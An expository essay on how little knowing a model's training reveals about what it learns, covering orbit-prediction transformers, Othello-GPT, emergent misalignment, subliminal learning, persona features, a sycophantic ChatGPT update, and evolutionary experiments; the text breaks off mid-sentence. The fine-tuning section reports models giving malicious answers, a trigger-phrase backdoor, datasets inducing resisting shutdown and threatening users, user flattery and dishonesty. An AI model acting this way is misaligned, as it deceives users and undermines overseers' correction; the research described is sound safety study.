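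*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicted planets' orbits as well as Johannes Kepler did had also learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the 17th century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

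### Ten million solar systems

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could predict positions the way a language model predicts tokens. The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

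These scores do not show whether the network uses forces, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict them. Someone who knows Newton's law can work out the force at every point on an orbit from a few examples. If the network already relied on masses and distances, it should also need only a few. The researchers first gave it the force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the sun's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

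They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each, and tested it on 1,000 others. A light planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone cannot reveal the full force. The researchers allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. To see what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of the answers:

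| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1·m2/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so they would give a planet the same force everywhere on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues also applied the search to the answers of a very simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law all five times, so it did not cause the errors in the other formulas.

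Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is a little misleading, because a single fine-tuned network gave all the answers and the five samples came from the same test set. If no short formula fits a set of numbers well, the search may return a different bad formula each time. The table is good evidence that the answers did not follow Newton's law, but it gives little evidence of what they did follow.

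The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably, so their positions carry more information about the masses. This time the search returned m1/e^r, which falls with distance but leaves out the other mass.

The researchers also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions with 10 of 450 forces filled in, and had to supply the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data contained a great deal of physics, including Newton's law in words, but this did not lead them to apply the law to unlabelled numbers.

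### Why predicting orbits did not require Newton's law

A circular orbit is the simplest case. If a planet moves through the same angle θ at every step, its positions relative to the star obey an exact rule:

next = 2·cos θ·current − previous

A network can estimate θ from earlier positions. Newton's law gives a similar rule by calculating the star's pull over a short time Δt:

next ≈ (2 − G·m2·Δt²/r³)·current − previous

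For the Earth and steps of one week, the first rule multiplies the current position by 1.98552 and the second by 1.98550. The first contains no mass or force and would work just as well for a ball whirled on a string. It is also slightly more accurate here, because the second treats the pull as constant during each step.

An elliptical orbit is harder to predict because the planet speeds up as it approaches the star, but a network given hundreds of earlier positions can estimate the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and then continue along it. Vafa and colleagues' simulation also worked from ellipses. It left out the planets' pull on one another, which is small, and found each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Newton's law implies these ellipses, so it is correctly called the law behind the data. But the program that generated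 the data did not need to calculate a force, and nothing in the data favoured Newton's description over Kepler's.

The physicist Ziming Liu compares transformers to people, who can predict a ball's flight without solving Newton's equations. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several models of the world can fit one task equally well, and that more varied tasks would distinguish between them. For example, Newton's law covers chaotic motion, but fitting ellipses does not work there.

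### A network that tracked a game board

In another experiment, the network did represent something that its training data never showed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

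The network, known as Othello-GPT, had 25 million weights and trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of its predicted moves are legal. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised the legal moves in all of them.

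*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the move before it, so anyone who knew the rules might have guessed that the network would keep track of the board. Li and colleagues checked this with probes, which are small separate models that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the probe takes the list of numbers that Othello-GPT computes after a move and predicts what is on a given square. If the probe is also right about new games, the activity contains that information.

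Li and colleagues could read the board this way, but they seemed to need a non-linear probe. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, are usually better evidence because they have less capacity to work out the answer themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. People describe the discs as black or white, but the network's label for each colour switches with every turn. Knowing the rules was enough to suggest that the network would represent the board, but not that it would do so in this form. The board representation does not seem to be peculiar to one network, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language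 models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match.

Later work examined how the network updates its board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 forum post, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", which found many separate rules of thumb rather than one coherent procedure. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 now belongs to the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* describes individual neurons with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. The official rule for flipping discs fits in a sentence and applies to every square in every direction. A network can get nearly the same results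 from many rules that each cover a few squares, and people who know only the official rule cannot tell where those local rules will fail.

Vafa and colleagues took a transformer trained on Othello, fine-tuned it to give each board an arbitrary label, and checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that had never been trained on Othello. On a more natural question, which colour has more discs, it was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the untrained network, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board. The trained network was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. The loss measures only how well the network predicts legal moves, so training does little directly to make it distinguish such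 boards.

### Making the network more Newtonian

The replies to the orbit study disagree about what went wrong. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and read the force with a linear probe. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe given only the raw positions. After fine-tuning on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erased the physics it was supposed to reveal. Their fine-tuning data contained only stars with the mass of the sun, and during fine-tuning the network partly lost its representation of speed and distance.

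This is a serious objection to the test on the sun's planets. It applies less clearly to the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report that the fine-tuning data for them contained stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Internò and colleagues also show that a probe can read the force from the network, but not that the network uses it. Over short steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly (next − 2·current + previous)/Δt², which is a weighted sum of three positions. A network that represents those positions therefore contains an approximate acceleration, even if it found the next position by continuing an ellipse. The formula Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe does include 1/r², but adds it to a leftover term instead of multiplying it by the masses.

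Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead. They first found a fault in the 7,000 bins, which started out as unrelated symbols, like the numbers in the modular addition network. The original network had not fully learned the bins' order by the end of training, and it represented a circular orbit internally as a blurred set of points in four clumps. They replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the team added random noise to the positions during training, which made the network more robust.

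With these changes, the network predicted orbits well but still did not represent the force precisely. When it could use 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

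This is the best evidence that designers can influence which description a network learns, since they switched from one to the other by changing a single setting. But they chose a context of two positions because they already knew that in Newton's mechanics the current and previous positions determine the next one. Two positions are enough only if the star's mass is known. Every star in their simulation had the same mass, and with unknown masses the network would have needed at least one more position. Limiting the context also made predictions worse, so a developer who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would have picked the Keplerian one.

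Other attempts to build in physics have had uneven results. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) had a transformer predict each planet's movement relative to its star, and added a training target that made its internal activity change more predictably as the planet moved. After fine-tuning on a few forces, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network, where 1 is exact agreement. That is still poor for a force that always points at the star, and it comes from a single original training run. Adding the target improved position forecasts in the original three runs, but it made the network less Newtonian by one physical measure. Angular momentum stays constant in a real orbit of this kind, and the predicted orbits conserved it less well than before.

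Designers have more control when they build part of the answer into the architecture. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of motion of the sun, planets and large moons, and symbolic regression recovered a force law equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues point out that the architecture already contained Newton's laws of motion, which describe how a force changes a body's movement. The designers had therefore already assumed that a force existed, and the network had to find what it was.

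Sometimes a network adopts a textbook method without such help. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on the motion of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The transformer used the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate how such a system moves over a given time. When researchers altered this quantity inside the network, its predictions shifted as the formula predicts. The orbit replies do not include a test of this kind for force.

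The experimenters could make a particular method more likely, but they still had to examine the trained network to see whether it had learned that method. Even then, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a probe detects only what researchers already know to look for. They looked for forces because of Newton and for ellipses because of Kepler, and they would have had no probe for a method that no physicist had thought of.

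## Fine-tuning experiments whose results experts did not foresee

Researchers can also test, without looking inside a network, whether knowing how it was trained means knowing what it learned. They can tell experts what data a model will train on, ask them how it will behave afterwards, then train it and compare its behavior with the predictions. If knowing the training procedure meant knowing the result, the experts should predict well.

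Such forecasts sometimes succeed, as the ones about ciphers did. People who claim to know what training produces should at least be able to predict it, though accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding. People compiled tide tables before anyone could explain the tides. Forecasts may also fail only because the forecaster rushed.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It is convenient for this test because a person can read a few thousand examples, whereas nobody can read the trillions of tokens in a model's original training data.

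### Insecure code

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asks for help with a program, such as one that copies a file, and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Owain Evans, the last author, discussed the work on the podcast AXRP (2025).

The fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested something dangerous. When a user asked which historical figures to invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. About 6% of the fine-tuned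 model's answers were misaligned on a set of questions the team had fixed in advance, and about 20% on the eight questions that brought out the effect most. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

The team came across this by accident. They had trained the model for an earlier project, on whether models can describe their own habits, and had asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100. It gave itself a low score, so Betley tried some open-ended questions. Evans suspected at first that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model and that some of its random answers happened to be nasty. The team therefore trained further models on altered versions of the data:

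| User's request | Assistant's answer | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Insecure code, no warning | 6% misaligned, or 20% on the eight selected questions |
| The same requests | Secure code | 1–2% misaligned at most |
| Insecure code for a computer security class | Insecure code | Misalignment mostly disappears |
| Ordinary help, sometimes with a trigger phrase | Insecure code only after the trigger | Misaligned only after the trigger |
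| Lists of numbers | Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment |

The security class is the most informative of these controls. The assistant still writes insecure code, but now the user wants it for a good reason. Someone who checked only the code could not have distinguished the dataset that made the model malicious from the one that mostly didn't.

The effect also depends on the model. Evans said, quoting from memory, that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions far more often, perhaps 60% of the time. Weaker models showed the effect much less with this dataset. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they may not recognise what is wrong with giving a novice flawed code. Even with the same model and data, the degree of misalignment varies between training runs.

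Some of the measured misalignment may come from the scoring. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, reports that a small model fine-tuned on harmless, real-life datasets also counts as misaligned under the usual method. According to the post, that method counts several kinds of answer that should not qualify. This is a reason to distrust small percentages, but scoring does not account for the whole effect, because a team at OpenAI reproduced it with a stricter definition and checked by hand that most of the high-scoring answers were malicious.

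### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising each item on a long list of possible outcomes would be. The list included the real results. According to posts by Evans quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

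The survey mattered because many people said afterwards that they had expected the result. One commenter thought it straightforward that a model trained to undermine its users in one area would do so in others. Another, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. His prediction was correct but did not specify which preferences would change, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to release the model. Evans replied to the doubters that a good theory would also have to explain the controls.

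The survey is still weak evidence. Evans calls it "a little survey", and the team ran it on its own results. Surprise ratings also don't show how unlikely people thought a result was, since a researcher could be surprised by an outcome they had given a one in five chance.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran a proper forecasting test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They first built an automated search for small datasets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. The search found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and writing as if in the 19th century. One dataset contains everyday questions and sensible answers, with no mention of distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

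Ye and colleagues then showed 25 machine learning researchers nine datasets each, from a selection of 64, and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They excluded four people who missed an obvious case. The other 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time. Most datasets produced several of the behaviours, so random guesses would have been right 50% of the time. If only the behaviour that the search targeted counts as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guesses.

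A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the researchers, scoring 86% by the first measure and 57% by the second. The 86% overstates its skill, because when the model missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, which is also higher than the researchers' score. The second measure gives a fairer comparison, with 57% for the model and 21% for the researchers.

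These datasets are not typical training data, since the search favoured ones whose effects are hard to guess. The human experts spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time. Many of the effects are also modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried. The effects therefore depend largely on the data, and the language model's score shows that a reader can predict some of them from the data alone, though the human experts mostly could not.

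### Preferences passed on through numbers

A careful reader could have found the flaws in the code used in the first experiment, but Evans's group later made a dataset with nothing bad in it. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Evans, reports that the group fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person, such as that his favourite composer was Wagner. Many people like Wagner, but only Adolf Hitler fits all 90 facts. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, which the fine-tuning data did not include. A well-read person who saw all the facts together might have identified him, but a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed every one.

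*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, went further by using training data that meant nothing to a human reader. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the design in four steps. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on these responses and then ask the student about the trait.

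The teacher's answers are lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and the researchers filter out any answer that refers to the trait. Even so, a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one such answer: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which follows the same design, trains each student on 10,000 answers and tests it with 50 questions.

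*From Data to Behavior* (2026) built datasets to make models favour pandas, the United Kingdom, New York City or Ronald Reagan. Human annotators and language models both screened the examples, which still appeared unrelated to any of these subjects.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the student and teacher having the same starting weights. They proved that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved, whatever the outputs are about.

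The network with two weights, whose output is w1·w2·x, can illustrate this. Suppose it also has a second output, w1·x, which stands for the preference. Teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1). Raising the teacher's w1 to 1.1 strengthens its preference and also changes its main output from x to 1.1x. The student then trains on the teacher's main output alone. Gradient descent keeps the student's two weights equal, so both end at the square root of 1.1, about 1.05. Its second output has risen from x to about 1.05x, about half as much as the teacher's, although that output never appeared in its training data.

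Another student starts at (−1, −1). Its main output is also x, and it learns the teacher's main output just as well, but its weights end at about −1.05. Its second output moves from −x to about −1.05x, away from the teacher's. The two students gave the same main output before and after training, but they acquired opposite preferences because they started from different weights.

In a language model the condition is looser than this example suggests. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every student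 in a control group did:

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures, so a shared starting point is not necessary, though the effect is usually small without one.

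Researchers do not agree on how the numbers carry the preference either. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it, which removes any pattern in the order. This kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in their smallest models, but only 5% to 36% in a larger type of model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. But Tang and colleagues found the effect without LoRA, when they trained all the weights by plain gradient descent.

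Where the signal lies in how often certain numbers appear, a person could find it by counting, but they could not tell from the counts that the student model would come to like elephants. Knowing which model generated the numbers is more useful. Anyone who has read Cloud and colleagues and knows that the data came from a biased copy of the same model can now expect the bias to spread to the student. That fact about the training supports a forecast that reading the examples would not.

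### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Such surprises also occur in products. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The company chose what to reward and how much each reward counted. It added a reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had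 been limiting the model's flattery.

Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model.

The flattery in GPT-4o was less surprising than the Nazi dinner party. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and someone could have guessed that a model rewarded for pleasing users might flatter them. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But thumbs-up data is often useful, as OpenAI points out, and one can't tell from the reward alone how heavily it must be weighted before a helpful model becomes a flatterer. OpenAI knew what had gone into the training but learned the result from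 its users, and even afterwards it wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

A later case at Anthropic more closely resembles the experiments. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset of business skills used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and that people discovered this only after its release. The data had looked like ordinary training material. Anthropic used the finding to improve how it trained the next model, Opus 4.8.

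### Personas inside the model

People who think training can be understood rightly point out that a surprising result need not stay mysterious. Researchers made fast progress on emergent misalignment once they knew about it.

Evans's explanation is that a chatbot writes the part of an assistant with a certain character. Before fine-tuning, that character is helpful and honest and would be unlikely to give a novice flawed code. Training has to make such code more likely, either by adding one exception to a decent character or by making the character malicious in general. The second change is easier because the text from which the model first learned contains plenty of generally malicious characters but hardly any who are kind except when writing Python. The explanation also accounts for the security class result, because a helpful teacher would write insecure code for a student who asked for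 it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. Bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also made the model malicious, and subtly wrong advice did so slightly more than absurd advice. The same happened to o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they rewarded wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they inferred that the training probably drew on something already present in the model. The retrained o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

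To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They gave the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and found ten that made it misaligned. Adding the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature was sometimes already unusually active in a fine-tuned model whose sampled answers still looked harmless.

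Later work traced these features back to the original training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such patterns form early in the original training and that patterns extracted at that stage can still steer the finished model. The training data and history partly explain the result, but the researchers had to find the features in a trained network before they knew what to trace.

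The explanation does not account for why the original model gave 6% misaligned answers and not 1% or 50%, and Evans told AXRP that nobody ultimately knows. Repairs are also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But according to Qureshi, Evans's group found that models repaired in similar ways often misbehaved again when a question resembled the original bad data. The group trained one model on mostly normal recipes, with harmful ingredients only in the seafood dishes. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

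### Forecasts that use the model as well as the data

"Persona Vectors" (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, used the idea of personas to forecast how fine-tuning would change a model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for evil, the researchers take the model's average activity when they instruct it to be evil and subtract its average activity when they instruct it to be kind. Before any fine-tuning, they can run a proposed dataset through the model and measure how far the activity lies in that direction. If the measurement is high, they expect fine-tuning on the data to make the model more evil.

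This forecast is made from the training data before training begins, so it is evidence against the claim that the results of fine-tuning cannot be foreseen. But the forecaster also needs measurements from inside the model that will be trained, because the dataset, the loss and the optimiser's settings are not enough.

Other forecasts published in 2026 also required examining the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity while it read the test questions, before any fine-tuning, and could predict from this how its alignment scores would vary afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used no internal measurements but still had to test the model. In its experiments with artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that the well-behaved model had learned reliably than from tasks it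 had learned poorly.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) claims most strongly that emergent misalignment is predictable. It argues that researchers should stop collecting odd results and describing models as if they were people, and should treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which training on some examples affects behaviour on similar ones. In its account, similarity depends on how the model represents the examples before fine-tuning. If that is right, a good enough forecaster would not have been surprised in 2025. But the researchers in Evans's survey could judge only how similar flawed code and praise for Hitler seem to a person, and they would have needed measurements to learn how similarly GPT-4o represents them.

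## Evolution: known rules, products that must be studied

Biologists are in a similar position. They have known the rules of natural selection since Charles Darwin, but they still have to examine an organism to find out how it works. The rules are that offspring vary, that they inherit some of the variation from their parents, and that the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Nobody could work out from these rules how a kidney filters blood. People can also discover a mechanism without knowing the rules. After cutting open animals and tying off their blood vessels, William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

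Many AI researchers compare training with evolution for this reason. The comparison could mislead, because nobody set the rules of natural evolution or recorded its steps, and biologists might understand organisms much better if somebody had. Two experiments help test that possibility, since in both people chose the starting point and the conditions and kept detailed records.

### A circuit nobody designed

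In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified the circuit.

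The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the waves lasts a tenth of a millisecond or more, and many people thought the task impossible.

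Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the result:

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁·V₁ − k₂·V₁₀|

Here V₁ is the output voltage added up over the five 1 kHz bursts, and V₁₀ is the same total for the 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero.

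The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as one in the middle. It spliced two parents together 70% of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. The whole run tested about a quarter of a million of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

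The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input. Around generation 2,550 the output consisted of waveforms that Thompson wrote would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the two voltages had changed places, which the absolute value in the formula allows. The output looked right at generation 3,500, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks in which he worked on another project.

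Thompson had written the selection rule and could read all 1,800 bits, but he did not know how the circuit worked. He first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not lower the score. This left 32 cells that mattered. Some of them had no path to the output. Fixing one of these ruined the circuit's performance, even though no other cell received its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

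The circuit also depended on conditions that the scoring formula did not include. It worked over the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved. When he warmed the chip with a light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population did almost perfectly there.

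Thompson and a colleague later explained much of this. They found that the circuit responds at the end of each pulse, which lasts 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. When the input goes high, all the circuit's feedback loops are broken within about 20 nanoseconds, and the cells stay still until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for the pulse's length, so something in the chip must register that length while the circuit is inactive. Computer simulations did not reproduce this, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. The researchers guessed that an unidentified part of the silicon slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse.

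They never identified the timing mechanism itself, but they worked out how the rest of the circuit turns this small effect into a steady output. They also explained the unconnected cells, which all lie on or beside the path of timing-critical signals and slightly adjust the delays. They concluded that the circuit was unlikely to fail suddenly after long use, because every pulse resets it.

Thompson's circuit makes the problem look harder than it is for neural networks, because part of its mechanism lay in the physics of one chip. A neural network gives the same outputs on any suitable computer, apart from rounding, so its weights and architecture fully specify what it computes. The computer scientist Danny Hillis gives an example without this complication in *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a 2016 interview for Web of Stories. He had evolved programs that sorted numbers more efficiently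 than any he could write. He could read every line but could not explain why the instructions sorted numbers. Wolfram, in *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, evolved patterns from very simple rules, selecting for height in one experiment and width in another. The patterns usually reached high fitness in complicated ways that were hard to understand, though occasionally he could see a mechanism.

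### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks. According to *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, Measuring Fitness*, researchers have moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day since, with a few interruptions. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before their glucose runs out, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can revive later. They know the ancestor, the food and the daily routine, so they have something very like a training history.

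The medium also contains citrate to bind metals, about twelve times as much of it as glucose. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. Anyone who knew the set-up could have predicted that a mutant able to eat citrate would thrive, but not when one would appear or what genetic change would produce it.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate by about generation 31,500. After generation 33,000, the citrate users dominated their flask, which then held several times as many bacteria. To find out whether the change came from a single very rare mutation or depended on earlier ones, the researchers revived 270 frozen clones from different times and let them evolve again. Citrate users appeared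 17 times, from 13 clones, all dating from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor never produced one, although Harvard Gazette puts the number of early cells tested at ten trillion. The change therefore depended on something in the population's history.

Finding the mechanism took several more years. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, read the genomes of 29 clones. All nine citrate users among them had at least one extra copy of a stretch of DNA, 2,933 letters long, that contains citT, the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The ancestor had citT too, but its promoter, the piece of DNA that switches the gene on, does not work when oxygen is present. The duplication happened to place a copy of citT behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, rnk, and that promoter does work in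 oxygen.

The researchers then checked this account by changing the bacteria:

| What they changed or examined | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced citT with genes that produce light | No light in oxygen with citT's own promoter, but weak light in evolved strains with the new arrangement |
| Put the rnk promoter in front of citT in a strain that could not use citrate | The strain could use citrate, though very weakly |
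| Examined 13 descendants of a citrate user that had lost the ability | All had lost the duplication |
| Added many copies of the new arrangement | The strain grew well on citrate |

The strain in the second test waited more than 60 hours after its glucose ran out before it grew on citrate. In the main experiment, the next transfer would have come long before that. It still had an advantage of 1.0% over its parent strain. If we take this to mean that it doubles 1.01 times whenever its rivals double once, then its numbers relative to theirs after n generations are

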